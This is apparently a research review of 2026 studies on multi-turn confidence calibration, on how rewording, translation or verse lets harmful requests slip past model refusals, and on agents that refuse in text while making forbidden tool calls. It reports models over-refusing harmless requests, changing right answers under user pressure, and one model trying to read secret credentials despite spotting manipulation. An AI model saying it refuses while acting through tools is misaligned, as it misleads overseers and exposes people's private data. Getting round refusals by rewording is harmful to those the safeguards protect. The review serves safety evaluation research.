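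The second measure, Kendall's $\tau$, checks whether confidence rises as clues accumulate. It compares every pair of turns in a dialogue:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in which confidence rises}-\text{pairs in which it falls}}{L(L-1)/2}.$$

If confidence is 20%, 40%, 30% and 60% over four turns, it rises in five of the six pairs of turns and falls in one, so $\tau$ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A value of 1 means that confidence rose at every turn, and 0 means no overall trend.

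Besides verbalized confidence and P(True), Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested self-consistency, the share of 20 sampled answers that match the guess. They also introduced P(Sufficient), the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether the information so far is enough to conclude that its guess is correct. The table shows InfoECE (lower is better) and $\tau$ (higher is better) for the larger models on GUESS, both multiplied by 100.

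| Method | Llama 70B: InfoECE | Llama 70B: $\tau$ | Qwen 72B: InfoECE | Qwen 72B: $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 65.5 | 16.9 | 67.0 | 52.8 |
| Verbalized after reasoning | 70.2 | 18.2 | 64.6 | 79.0 |
| Self-consistency | 56.9 | 2.6 | 68.9 | 12.5 |
| P(True) | 80.0 | 3.3 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| P(Sufficient) | 5.3 | 81.5 | 28.3 | 83.8 |

Confidence can rise steadily and still be far too high. When Qwen stated its confidence after reasoning, $\tau$ was 79.0, but the average error was almost 65 points.

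P(Sufficient) did best on both measures here, though it measures something different from the other methods. If the clues fit two cities equally well, a guess has a 50% chance of being right, but an ideal judge would give "yes" a probability of 0 because the information is not sufficient. P(Sufficient) should therefore tend to be low, which is an advantage on GUESS, where the four models were right only 13% to 19% of the time. On two sets of quiz questions with gradually easier clues, self-consistency was often better calibrated.

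### Dialogue or summary

To test the effect of form directly, Zhang, Yang and colleagues had a language model write a short summary of the clues from each dialogue, then gave the tested models that summary in a single prompt. They report a mean difference in accuracy of less than 1 point, but individual differences were larger. On 20Q, Llama 8B's accuracy rose from 24.95% to 27.16% with the summary, and Llama 70B's fell from 33.87% to 32.31%. These differences may be due to chance, because an accuracy of 25% over 1,848 turns has a standard error of about 1 point even if the turns are independent.

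Confidence changed far more. On the same game, Qwen 7B's average P(Sufficient) fell from 63.1% with the dialogue to 13.2% with the summary. This brought it closer to the model's accuracy of about 25%, as the model went from very overconfident to less severely underconfident. Llama 70B's calibration got worse, as its P(Sufficient) fell from 34.8%, which was close to its accuracy, to 15.3%, about half its accuracy.

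Model size doesn't explain whether summaries improve or harm the calibration of P(Sufficient). According to an appendix to the study, they improve it in larger models and harm it in smaller ones. But the appendix's dialogue figures for Llama agree with the main results only if the two models' labels are swapped. With the labels corrected, the summary improves calibration for the smaller Llama model and harms it for the larger one. It also improves calibration for Qwen 72B on GUESS.

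Confidence measured by other methods rose in some cases and fell in others. On GUESS, Llama 8B's P(True) fell from 80.7% to 51.6%, while Llama 70B's verbalized confidence rose from 80.6% to 87.7%.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest that P(Sufficient) relies on the structure of the turns, which the summary removes. But the summary also changes the wording and length, and may lose details. A stricter control would be to paste the original questions and answers into one message, as Laban and Hayashi did with their pieces.

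### Adding an empty turn

Confidence may rise because there are more turns rather than because of the clues. To check this, Zhang, Yang and colleagues replaced a real clue with a placebo, a question and answer that reveal nothing, such as one establishing that the city has roads. The placebo is a small amount of padding and doesn't change the correct answer. The table shows average confidence on GUESS, in percent.

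| Model | P(True): before | P(True): after placebo | P(True): after real clue | P(Sufficient): before | P(Sufficient): after placebo | P(Sufficient): after real clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 73.6 | 85.4 | 83.3 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 54.0 |
| Llama 70B | 88.2 | 88.1 | 95.2 | 14.3 | 3.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 39.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 41.4 | 20.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 52.0 | 66.6 | 81.3 | 65.0 | 53.2 | 52.0 |

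The placebo raised P(True) by 11.8 points for Llama 8B, more than a real clue did, and by 14.6 points for Qwen 72B. Verbalized confidence and self-consistency changed by less than 5 points on this game.

After a placebo clue, which adds no information, P(Sufficient) fell by 11 to 21 points for three of the four models. It should not have changed, because a placebo does not make the earlier clues any less sufficient. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, however, count the drop in the probe's favour because it "penalizes" an uninformative turn. For Qwen 72B, a real clue lowered P(Sufficient) about as much as the placebo did. Across both games and all five methods, 18 of the 40 placebo effects were statistically significant at the 5% level, when about two would be expected by chance.

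### Why the two studies disagree about accuracy

Laban and Hayashi found large losses over several turns, while Zhang, Yang and colleagues found almost none. One likely reason is that a new clue about a city requires the model at most to name a different city, but a new requirement for a program can force it to revise the whole solution. Laban and Hayashi saw no loss when they split a translation task, because a model can translate each new batch of sentences without changing its earlier translations. Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out that their games need no complicated arithmetic.

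*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) reports a result between these extremes. It tested ten models on 750 questions that require several linked facts, with each question split into pieces. In one question, a clue is that the person who voices a certain cartoon character also created the thing in question, so the model must first identify that person. Without access to documents, the average score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 23.0 to 19.0 out of 100. Rewording accounted for 2.5 points of this drop. Spreading the pieces over several turns accounted for the other 1.5, about 7% of the score when the pieces were given all at once. A 7% loss from an accuracy of 25% would be less than 2 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise in the guessing games.

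When the models could search documents, the total loss was 5.1 points on average, and rewording could lower scores more because it changed what the search found. With simple keyword search, joining the reworded pieces in one query lowered the score by 11.7 points. Spreading the pieces over several turns recovered 5.2 of those points because each turn triggered a new search.

The other likely reason is the model's own replies. Laban and Hayashi's models had their earlier mistakes still in the conversation, while the guessing games removed every earlier guess. The games' instructions also stated from the start that the model would receive clues and should guess, which made it less likely to misread an incomplete request. But Handa and Azad's conversations included the models' own replies and still showed only a small effect of turns, which suggests that the type of task matters more. Li and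 colleagues replaced the replies in six kinds of task, but none of these was a guessing game or a short factual question. A simple test would be to add each model's own guesses back into the guessing games.

### When the user disagrees

A user can also challenge the model's answer in a later turn. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked factual questions and then tried to persuade the model to change its answer. The correct answer stays the same, but the content changes as well as the form, because the user adds a claim that the model is wrong. It can be reasonable to treat such a claim as evidence, so a calibrated model could change its answer, but its confidence should still match its accuracy.

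They measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For an answer with $n$ tokens,

$$c = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p_j\Bigr),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$ given everything before it. They then computed ECE separately for each turn.

Llama-3.1-8B became more overconfident between the first and second turns. Its ECE rose from 6.4% to 26.4% on TriviaQA, from 7.3% to 21.6% on SciQ and from 24.1% to 35.0% on Natural Questions. It changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse, and in 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had just switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Gemma-2-9B was more stable, with ECE rising by 2.9 points when averaged over several ways of measuring confidence, compared with about 10 for Llama and Qwen2.5-7B.

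Much of the error comes from measuring the answer's probability after the persuasive message. When Zhang, Li and colleagues scored second-turn answers against the original question alone, ECE fell from 26.4% to 8.1% for Llama and from 33.4% to 24.7% for Qwen. Kim and Kang held answers fixed and also found that token probabilities depended on the surrounding text. Leaving out the conversation when scoring an answer therefore partly corrects the error.

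### Calibrating each turn separately

Their own repair, MTCal, adds a small neural network that reads the language model's internal state and outputs a confidence figure. The language model itself does not change. To train the network, they sort the answers at each turn into bins by token probability and calculate the share of right answers in each bin. The network learns to output that share. Its error on a conversation with $T$ turns is

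$$\frac{(a_1-c_1)^2+\dots+(a_T-c_T)^2}{T},$$

where $c_t$ is the network's confidence at turn $t$ and $a_t$ is the share of right answers in that answer's bin at the same turn. Training minimises the average of this error over all conversations. ECE itself is unsuitable as a training target because sorting answers into bins is not a smooth operation.

A comparison version, DCal, pools all turns when calculating accuracy. The table shows ECE on TriviaQA, in percent.

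| Model | Token probability: turn 1 | Token probability: turn 2 | DCal: turn 1 | DCal: turn 2 | MTCal: turn 1 | MTCal: turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 26.4 | 6.6 | 21.3 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.1 | 33.4 | 8.0 | 14.5 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.2 | 15.5 | 14.7 | 16.4 | 8.3 | 9.2 |

Pooling the turns hid an error in DCal's calibration. For Llama, DCal's ECE was 8.4% over all turns together, which looks acceptable, but 21.3% at the second turn. MTCal's ECE was below 10% at both turns for every model and question set. Its Brier score improved less, from 0.222 to 0.200 for Llama on TriviaQA.

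When Zhang, Li and colleagues trained MTCal only on TriviaQA, it also worked almost as well on SciQ and Natural Questions. This shows it can transfer to new questions, but the user's replies in all the conversations came from the same set of persuasive messages, so it may not work as well when a user adds details or corrects a genuine mistake.

A method called ConfChat uses MTCal's confidence and the model's first-turn preferences to influence which tokens the model chooses. It raised first-turn accuracy by 1.3 points on average and kept accuracy fairly stable under pushback. It is slow because it needs a confidence figure for several candidate tokens at every step.

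MTCal requires access to a model's internal states, so outside researchers can't apply it to closed models. It was tested on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the guessing games used open models with 7 to 72 billion. The accuracy tests included much newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, but neither confidence study did.

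## The same harmful request in different wording

Most safety benchmarks contain only one standard version of each harmful request, usually in English, so they can't show whether a model would refuse the same request in other words. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such benchmarks miss. Rewording had little effect on how often models gave harmful answers, but it changed which requests they answered.

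### How the test worked

Zhou and colleagues took 370 requests from two public benchmarks, covering physical harm, cyber-abuse, fraud and violent crime. They prepared four other forms of each request in advance, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. Automatic tools produced three and a language model produced the fourth. Five models then received the same 1,850 prompts at temperature 0. In some earlier tests, the model under test had to reword the request itself, so the results depended on its skill at rewording as well as its safety.

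Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each reply refused the request and, separately, whether it contained harmful content of practical use. None of the five tested models came from Claude's developer, Anthropic. A reply that doesn't refuse may still contain nothing dangerous. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of the standard requests and only 58.6% of the Chinese ones, but its rate of harmful answers also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%.

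The judge also checked whether each new form kept the original intent. It approved 92% to 94% of the prompts in three of the forms, but only 82.4% in the fourth, which sometimes turned a request into an abstract question. A harmless answer to such a question doesn't show that the model is safe. Leaving out the prompts whose intent had changed made little difference to the main results. But the same judge rated both the intent and the replies, so its mistakes on the two could be related.

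### Why the union exceeds every single rate

No single form was the most dangerous for every model. Averaged over the five models, the rate of harmful answers was 12.4% for the standard form and between 7.9% and 12.5% for the others. Zhou and colleagues compared each new form with the standard one for each model, and only six of the 20 differences were statistically significant. In five of those, the rewording made the model safer. In the sixth, GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful answers rose from 7.6% to 13.5% when the requests were in Chinese. The tests could easily have missed smaller effects, because few requests changed outcome in any one comparison.

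The picture changes when one counts the requests that produced a harmful answer in at least one form, known as the union of failures.

| Model | Standard form | Worst single form | At least one of five forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

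The union exceeded the worst single form by 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points. An invented example with ten requests and three forms shows how this happens.

| Form | Requests that get a harmful answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 and 2 | 20% |
| Second | 2 and 3 | 20% |
| Third | 1 and 4 | 20% |
| At least one form | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 40% |

Every form has the same rate, so a comparison of averages finds no effect. But the standard form misses requests 3 and 4. In general, let $u_{if}$ be 1 if request $i$ gets a harmful answer in form $f$, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ requests,

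$$\text{worst single form} = \max_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_{if}, \qquad \text{union} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_f u_{if}.$$

The union can never be smaller than the worst single rate, and the two are equal only if every failure also occurs in the worst form. The union was larger for all five models, as expected, so the size of the gap is more informative. If failures in different forms were unrelated, the unions would have been between 26% and 58%. They were between 12% and 28%, so each model mostly failed on the same requests across forms. Part of this overlap may come from the rewriting, since three of the forms used the same translation software.

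Between 5% and 13% of the 370 requests were safe in the standard form and unsafe in some other form. Among only the requests that were safe in the standard form, the share is 6% to 15%.

On average, one form chosen at random revealed 53% of the failures found using all five forms, while two revealed 73% and three revealed 85%. The standard form revealed 58%, slightly more than a random one. These percentages count only failures found with these five forms, so adding a sixth would probably reveal new failures and lower the percentages.

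Whether a standard benchmark makes models look too safe depends on how people use the models. If someone asks once, in any of these forms, the average rate matters, and the standard form slightly overstates it (12.4%, compared with 10.5% for the other four forms). If someone keeps rewording a request until the model answers, the union across forms matters instead.

### Chance and judging errors

More attempts also give random variation more chances to produce a harmful answer. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues sent the standard form of each request five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The wording of the replies often changed, but the judge's verdict on whether they were harmful never did. Repetition therefore revealed no new failures in 370 requests, with an upper confidence limit of 1.0%. Rewording had revealed new failures on 9.2% of requests for GPT-4o-mini and 6.2% for DeepSeek-V3,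 so chance explains very little of the effect in these two models. Zhou and colleagues did not run this test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest effect.

Other models can be less stable. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and kept the wording fixed. Over five runs at temperature 0, 5% to 12% of the prompts received different labels, depending on the model. At temperature 1, the range was 13% to 24%.

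These figures are not directly comparable with those from Zhou and colleagues. Larsen used three labels, so a change from a refusal to a partial answer also counts, and some of the changes were errors by the judge. Larsen's prompts also included 112 about copyrighted material, a category Zhou and colleagues didn't have. In a detailed analysis of one model, 89% of these were unstable, compared with 22% of the prompts about hacking. Still, a noise level of zero in two models at temperature 0 may not hold for other models or for ordinary use, where the temperature is often higher.

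Judging errors are harder to rule out. A second judge, GPT-4o, relabelled 250 of the replies and agreed with Claude on 95.2% of them, but most of the replies were clearly safe and so easy to agree on. Claude labelled 21 replies harmful and GPT-4o labelled 19. Since they disagreed on 12 replies in total, both judges labelled only 14 of the same replies harmful. GPT-4o labelled the other third of Claude's harmful replies safe.

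This matters more for a union across forms than for a single rate, because one false alarm in any form is enough to count a request as a failure. If all seven disputed replies were false alarms, a rate of 2.8%, and such errors occurred independently in each form, four extra forms would add false failures on up to $1 - 0.972^4$, or about 11%, of the requests, which is as large as most of the reported effects.

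The true error is probably much smaller. A human annotator labelled 185 replies without seeing Claude's verdicts, and the two agreed well on which were harmful, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The repeated runs are weaker evidence on this point, because repeating the standard form would not reveal an error that occurs only with replies to another form.

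### Changing the judge's instructions

The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect the result. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected replies from six models to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under twelve versions of its instructions. All twelve used the same definition of harm. In some, the judge had to assess each claim in a reply separately, and in others it had to give one overall verdict. Some also gave it the role of an expert. Each combination came in three wordings.

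DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, even though its replies were identical throughout. The instructions that produced these two extremes differed in procedure and role as well as wording. When only the wording changed, the rate still ranged from 13.3% to 33.3%. GPT-4.1's rate never varied by more than 2.1 points.

DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under every version, but models with similar rates often changed order. No human labelled the replies, so it is unknown which version was most accurate.

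Much of this sensitivity comes from copyright requests, whose measured rate varied by 39.6 points across the twelve versions. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. The results from Zhou and colleagues are probably less sensitive, because they included no copyright requests and judged every form with the same instructions. But they used the same judge model and only one version of its instructions, and a variation of 3 to 5 points is about as large as most of their gaps between the union and the worst form.

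*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 LLM judges and found that they mostly kept to their own definition of unsafe, even when instructed to use a different one. Incidental wording may therefore affect a judge's verdict even when deliberately changing the definition does not.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found that judges gave inconsistent verdicts on translated or paraphrased versions of the same reply. This inconsistency is a particular risk when a test compares languages. Zhou and colleagues describe agreement in their human check as stable, but kappa for harmful content was somewhat lower in Chinese (0.82) and in mixed Chinese and English (0.81) than in English (0.92).

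Bellibatlu and colleagues separate the effect of wording from a judge's own noise. A judge labels each item twice under each of two wordings of an instruction, and they subtract its agreement with itself under the same wording from its agreement across the two wordings. In tests of 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most of all when the judge rated a summary from one to five. None of the tasks concerned safety. They warn that a very noisy judge can look insensitive to wording because its agreement is already low, so they don't interpret results where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

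Counting keywords is a poor alternative to a judge. Zhou and colleagues also tried a keyword detector, which labelled fewer than 1% of replies harmful and missed most of the harmful replies that Claude identified. Kim (2026), in *Same Intent, Different Actions*, gave three Qwen3 models 52 harmful requests in six Korean forms and found no unsafe text replies. But the scorer relied on expressions of compliance and refusal, so this is weak evidence that the models were safe in every form.

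### Harmless requests

Rewording can also make a model refuse something harmless. Zhou and colleagues repeated their test with 250 safe requests that look risky. Between 6% and 18% of these were answered in the standard form but refused in some other form. Rewording made Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 refuse harmless requests more often than it made them give harmful answers to harmful ones. The harmless and harmful requests covered different topics, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

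Wording can also affect whether models refuse everyday questions. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), a version that asked for a list of providers never led to a refusal, while versions that asked for advice or about trust led to refusals 64% to 84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. These requests are only approximately the same, though, because recommending someone to trust is a stronger commitment than listing names.

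Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) argue in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* that how often a model refuses harmless requests should be measured separately from how consistently it refuses them. They built about 10,000 prompts from 2,000 harmless requests and their paraphrases. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but by the paper's proposed measure, 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were seriously inconsistent, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

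The distinction is useful, but the measure has problems. It compares each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model accepted, which need not be paraphrases of the same request. It scores how differently the model processes the refused and accepted prompts, using the distance between their tokens' representations, token probabilities and how predictable each text is to the model. A larger difference counts as greater inconsistency, but it could also mean that the prompts are less alike. The scores also vary little, averaging 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, and the threshold for a serious inconsistency is 0.75. A small difference in average score therefore produces a hundredfold difference in the reported rate. Reporting how many groups of paraphrases received both answers and refusals would be simpler.

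Sometimes the content added to a prompt matters more than its wording. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more requests when the prompt said the request came from a lawyer or a supreme court. Paraphrasing this claim did not reverse the effect. With two wordings of the lawyer claim, a Llama model refused 11 and 12 requests out of 200, while Apertus, a Swiss open model, refused 34 and 57. The study attributes the effect to the claim itself, but the wording clearly changed the size of the effect for Apertus.

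### Explanations

The best-known explanation for why models fail to refuse reworded harmful requests is *mismatched generalization*, which Wei and colleagues described in *Jailbroken* (2023). A language model first learns from a huge variety of text, then gets much narrower safety training. It may therefore be able to handle a request in a form that its safety training did not cover, and answer it like any other request. Making the model larger does not solve this, because a more capable model can handle more forms, while its safety training may cover no more than before.

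Some results across languages fit this account well. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested open models on harmful requests in 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 32B gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the English prompts and 2.4% of the French ones, but to about 25% of those in Bengali and Albanian. But Llama 3.3 70B's rate was 8.0% in English, 0.4% in Dutch and 16.0% in Yoruba, and Qwen3.5-27B's did not exceed 1.2% in any language. Style can also matter. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models of every family tested gave harmful answers more often when requests were in verse than in prose.

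Ordinary paraphrases have a less consistent effect. Neuwinger and colleagues used two benchmarks to compare a main version of each request with paraphrases in the same language. The table shows the rates of harmful answers.

| Model | HarmBench: main version | HarmBench: paraphrases | WildGuard: main version | WildGuard: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
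| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13.9% | 13.3% | 9.3% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.4% | 5.3% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Apertus 8B | 11.3% | 9.4% | 9.3% | 10.9% |
| Apertus 70B | 15.0% | 11.8% | 11.7% | 15.4% |

Paraphrases were less harmful for six of the seven models on HarmBench, but more harmful for all seven on WildGuard. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest this is because HarmBench requests are single direct sentences, which a paraphrase mostly restates. WildGuard prompts are longer and often set up a misleading context, which a paraphrase can change. If so, the HarmBench comparison is the better test of wording alone.

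The averages again combine changes in both directions. For Olmo on HarmBench, paraphrases had a lower rate overall than the main version. But they did worse in 3,351 of the request and language combinations where the two rates differed, while the main version did worse in 2,795.

Counting a request as a failure if any of its versions gets a harmful answer can also make a fairly safe model look unsafe when there are very many versions. Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of the translated and paraphrased HarmBench prompts, but 42% of the original requests had at least one failure among about 870 versions. These versions differed in details as well as language and wording, so they do not all have the same content. If failures had been unrelated, about 97% of the requests would have had at least one, so the model's failures were concentrated on certain requests.

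Mismatched generalization can explain why a model fails to refuse a harmful request in an unfamiliar form, but not why rewording often makes the model safer or makes it refuse harmless requests. Some of these changes may occur because a request is close to the threshold for refusal, so a slight shift in the model's estimate of harm flips the decision either way. The average rate would then stay about the same while the union across wordings grew, which is what Zhou and colleagues observed. They did not test this explanation, and it could be true alongside gaps in safety training that affect only some forms.

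The right fix also depends on what goes wrong inside the model. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) cites evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A new form might stop a model from recognising harm, which would call for more or better safety data. Or the model might still recognise the harm but not refuse, which would call for repairing the link between recognition and refusal. Refusal rates look the same in both cases, and the study's attempt to distinguish the cases by reading the model's internal state failed.

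## Refusing in text while carrying out the request through a tool

Rewording changes a model's input, but the form of its output can change too, because many models now act through software as well as write replies. In the usual arrangement, described in OpenAI's *function calling* guide, a developer gives the model a list of tools that specifies the data each one needs. The model can then produce a tool call, which is structured data such as the name of a record-search tool and a patient's number. The developer's software looks up the data or takes the action, then returns the result to the model, which writes a reply for the user.

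Harmful text usually needs a reader to act on it, but a harmful tool call can take effect as soon as the software runs it. A model that refuses a request in writing should therefore not carry it out through a tool either.

### Refusals and calls in one conversation

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models as assistants in six settings, including a drug trial, a school and a law firm. Each setting had simulated tools and seven scenarios in which a user wanted the assistant to do something it must not do, such as open restricted records. Some users asked directly and others tried to manipulate the model. The models received neutral instructions, instructions to check authorization and protect personal data, or instructions that encouraged tool use. The tests produced 13,533 conversations.

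A conversation is a gap case if the model makes at least one forbidden call but its final reply contains a refusal and none of the personal data planted in the tools. The table shows the share of conversations with a forbidden call and the share that were gap cases.

| Model | Forbidden call: neutral | Forbidden call: safety instructions | Gap: neutral | Gap: safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
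| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 21% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 4% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 8% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 7% | 4% |

Safety instructions reduced forbidden calls for every model, but the gap rate fell for only four of them and rose for Grok and DeepSeek. The 219 gap cases that remained were about 5% of the conversations with those instructions, and almost half of the cases (108) were in the law firm.

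This can happen because the gap rate is a product of two quantities:

$$\Pr(\text{gap}) = \Pr(\text{refusal}) \times \Pr(\text{forbidden call} \mid \text{refusal}).$$

If a model refuses more often but still makes the call in some of those conversations, its gap rate can rise even as it becomes safer overall. A model that never refuses has a gap rate of 0, however many forbidden calls it makes. DeepSeek came close to this when the instructions encouraged tool use, with a gap rate of 1% even though half of its conversations contained a forbidden call.

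The second factor, how often a model makes a forbidden call despite refusing, indicates how far its refusals can be trusted. With instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 conversations where it refused (79%), compared with 7% for Claude.

The rate of forbidden calls can also mislead, because a model can lower it by not using tools. Under neutral instructions, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of conversations. In the neutral conversations where the models did use tools, each of the six made a forbidden call 76% to 89% of the time.

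A gap case may also involve no contradiction. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the reply given after all the calls had ended, so a model might have opened a record, found that it was confidential and then refused to pass it on. The refusal would make sense, even though the access was still forbidden. They point out that 167 of the 219 cases involved only one forbidden call, which they think is hard to explain as exploration. But one forbidden call is what we would expect if the model refused after reading the record.

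Blocked calls may account for other cases. In a third of the conversations, software blocked forbidden calls and notified the model. The published rates imply roughly 1,000 gap cases across all three sets of instructions, and only 511 came from the two thirds without blocking, so gap cases were about twice as common with blocking. A model that reports a blocked call may use words that the scoring program counts as a refusal. Blocking also keeps personal data out of the reply, and the absence of such data is one of the conditions for a gap case.

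Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, avoid both problems by looking at the text a model writes in the same turn as the tool call, before any result comes back. They gave seven open models 296 harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool that fetches the page. A written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the resulting calls, ranging from 0% for Mistral-7B to 46.6% for Mistral Nemo.

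This tool only reads a page, which can be legitimate even when the request is harmful, for example if the model needs to classify the content, so the study also scored the final answers. On average, the models gave a harmful answer after 74.5% of their tool calls. Mistral-7B, the model with no contradictions, fetched the page for only 7.8% of the requests but gave harmful answers to 67.2%, mostly without using the tool.

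### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, define the gap differently. Among the requests a model refuses in chat, it is the share for which the model makes a forbidden call in a separate run with tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts in sets of three, with one for a chat without tools, one for a model with tools, and one that also puts pressure on the model. Half the sets contain harmful requests.

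| Model | Refused in chat | Gap with tools | Gap with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

The highest figure, 66%, applies only to Qwen under pressure. Command R's gap is low partly because it rarely used tools. Without added pressure, it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were forbidden.

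A refusal in chat still partly predicts what a model will do with tools. The published rates imply that Llama made forbidden calls for about 48% of the requests it had not refused in chat, compared with 23% of those it had refused. For Qwen, the difference was smaller, at 62% and 52%.

Comparing chat with tool use shows the effect of form alone only if nothing else relevant changes, but adding tools also changes the setting. For example, hospital staff with access to a records system are usually allowed to open some of the records, so a model with a records tool might infer that its user has permission. The same request in an ordinary chat would look like it came from an outsider.

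Cartagena and Teixeira describe a conversation in which Claude made a similar inference. Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it but still tried to read four secret credentials, because it assumed that the tools' access controls would stop anything improper. This inference could justify a different decision when a request is ambiguous, but it is a poor excuse when the user openly asks to bypass the access rules, as in some of the prompts from Gupta and colleagues.

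Those prompts also differ in wording, because the chat versions do not mention tools and the others name specific ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of having tools from the effect of this wording.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compares models with and without tools, using identical prompts and rules. In a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer, Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rules when it had no tools. With tools, it broke them or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. A model without tools cannot make a transfer, so this compares what the model writes about a rule with what it does. The test covers only one kind of task and two models.

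*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to separate these effects. The researchers took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), and changed the instructions and tools around each request but not its wording. The table shows refusal rates for two of their eight open models and the average over all eight.

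| Condition | Average | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| Instructions for an agent, but no tools | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Tools visible, request for a prose answer | 77% | 55% | 87% |
| The same, with general instructions to use tools | 69% | 40% | 85% |
| Request to carry out the task with tools | 53% | 10% | 78% |

Telling a model that it was an agent had little effect on how often it refused. Showing it tools reduced refusals even when it was supposed to answer in prose, and directly asking it to use them reduced refusals further.

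However, the scoring changes at the same point as the behaviour. In the first two conditions, another model judged whether the reply was a refusal. In the others, a program checked whether the model had called the relevant tool. In those conditions, a reply that contains both a written refusal and the call counts as compliance, although a judge that read only the text might have called it a refusal. Some of the drop may come from such replies. The experiment also can't rule out that the model infers it has permission, because seeing the tools may prompt that inference.

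Contradictions within one turn, like those Nawal and colleagues found, are better evidence on this point. The refusal and the tool call share the same prompt, tools and user, so a difference in setting cannot explain the contradiction. But these cases do not show how the model would have behaved without tools, which the paired tests measure.

### The refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. A model's internal state at a given point is a long list of numbers, $x$. They recorded it in chats without tools, just before the model began its reply, and averaged it separately for harmful and benign requests. The difference between the averages gives a direction,

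$$\hat r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{benign}}}{\|\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{benign}}\|},$$

and the strength of the refusal signal is $s(x) = x \cdot \hat r$. For harmful requests, this signal was weaker with tools than without them in four of the five models. Llama was the exception. In all five, a weaker signal predicted forbidden calls fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86.

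To test whether the weaker signal causes the calls, they restored it to its strength in the matching chat, $s_{\text{chat}}$, and left the rest of the internal state alone:

$$x' = x + \bigl(s_{\text{chat}} - s(x)\bigr)\hat r.$$

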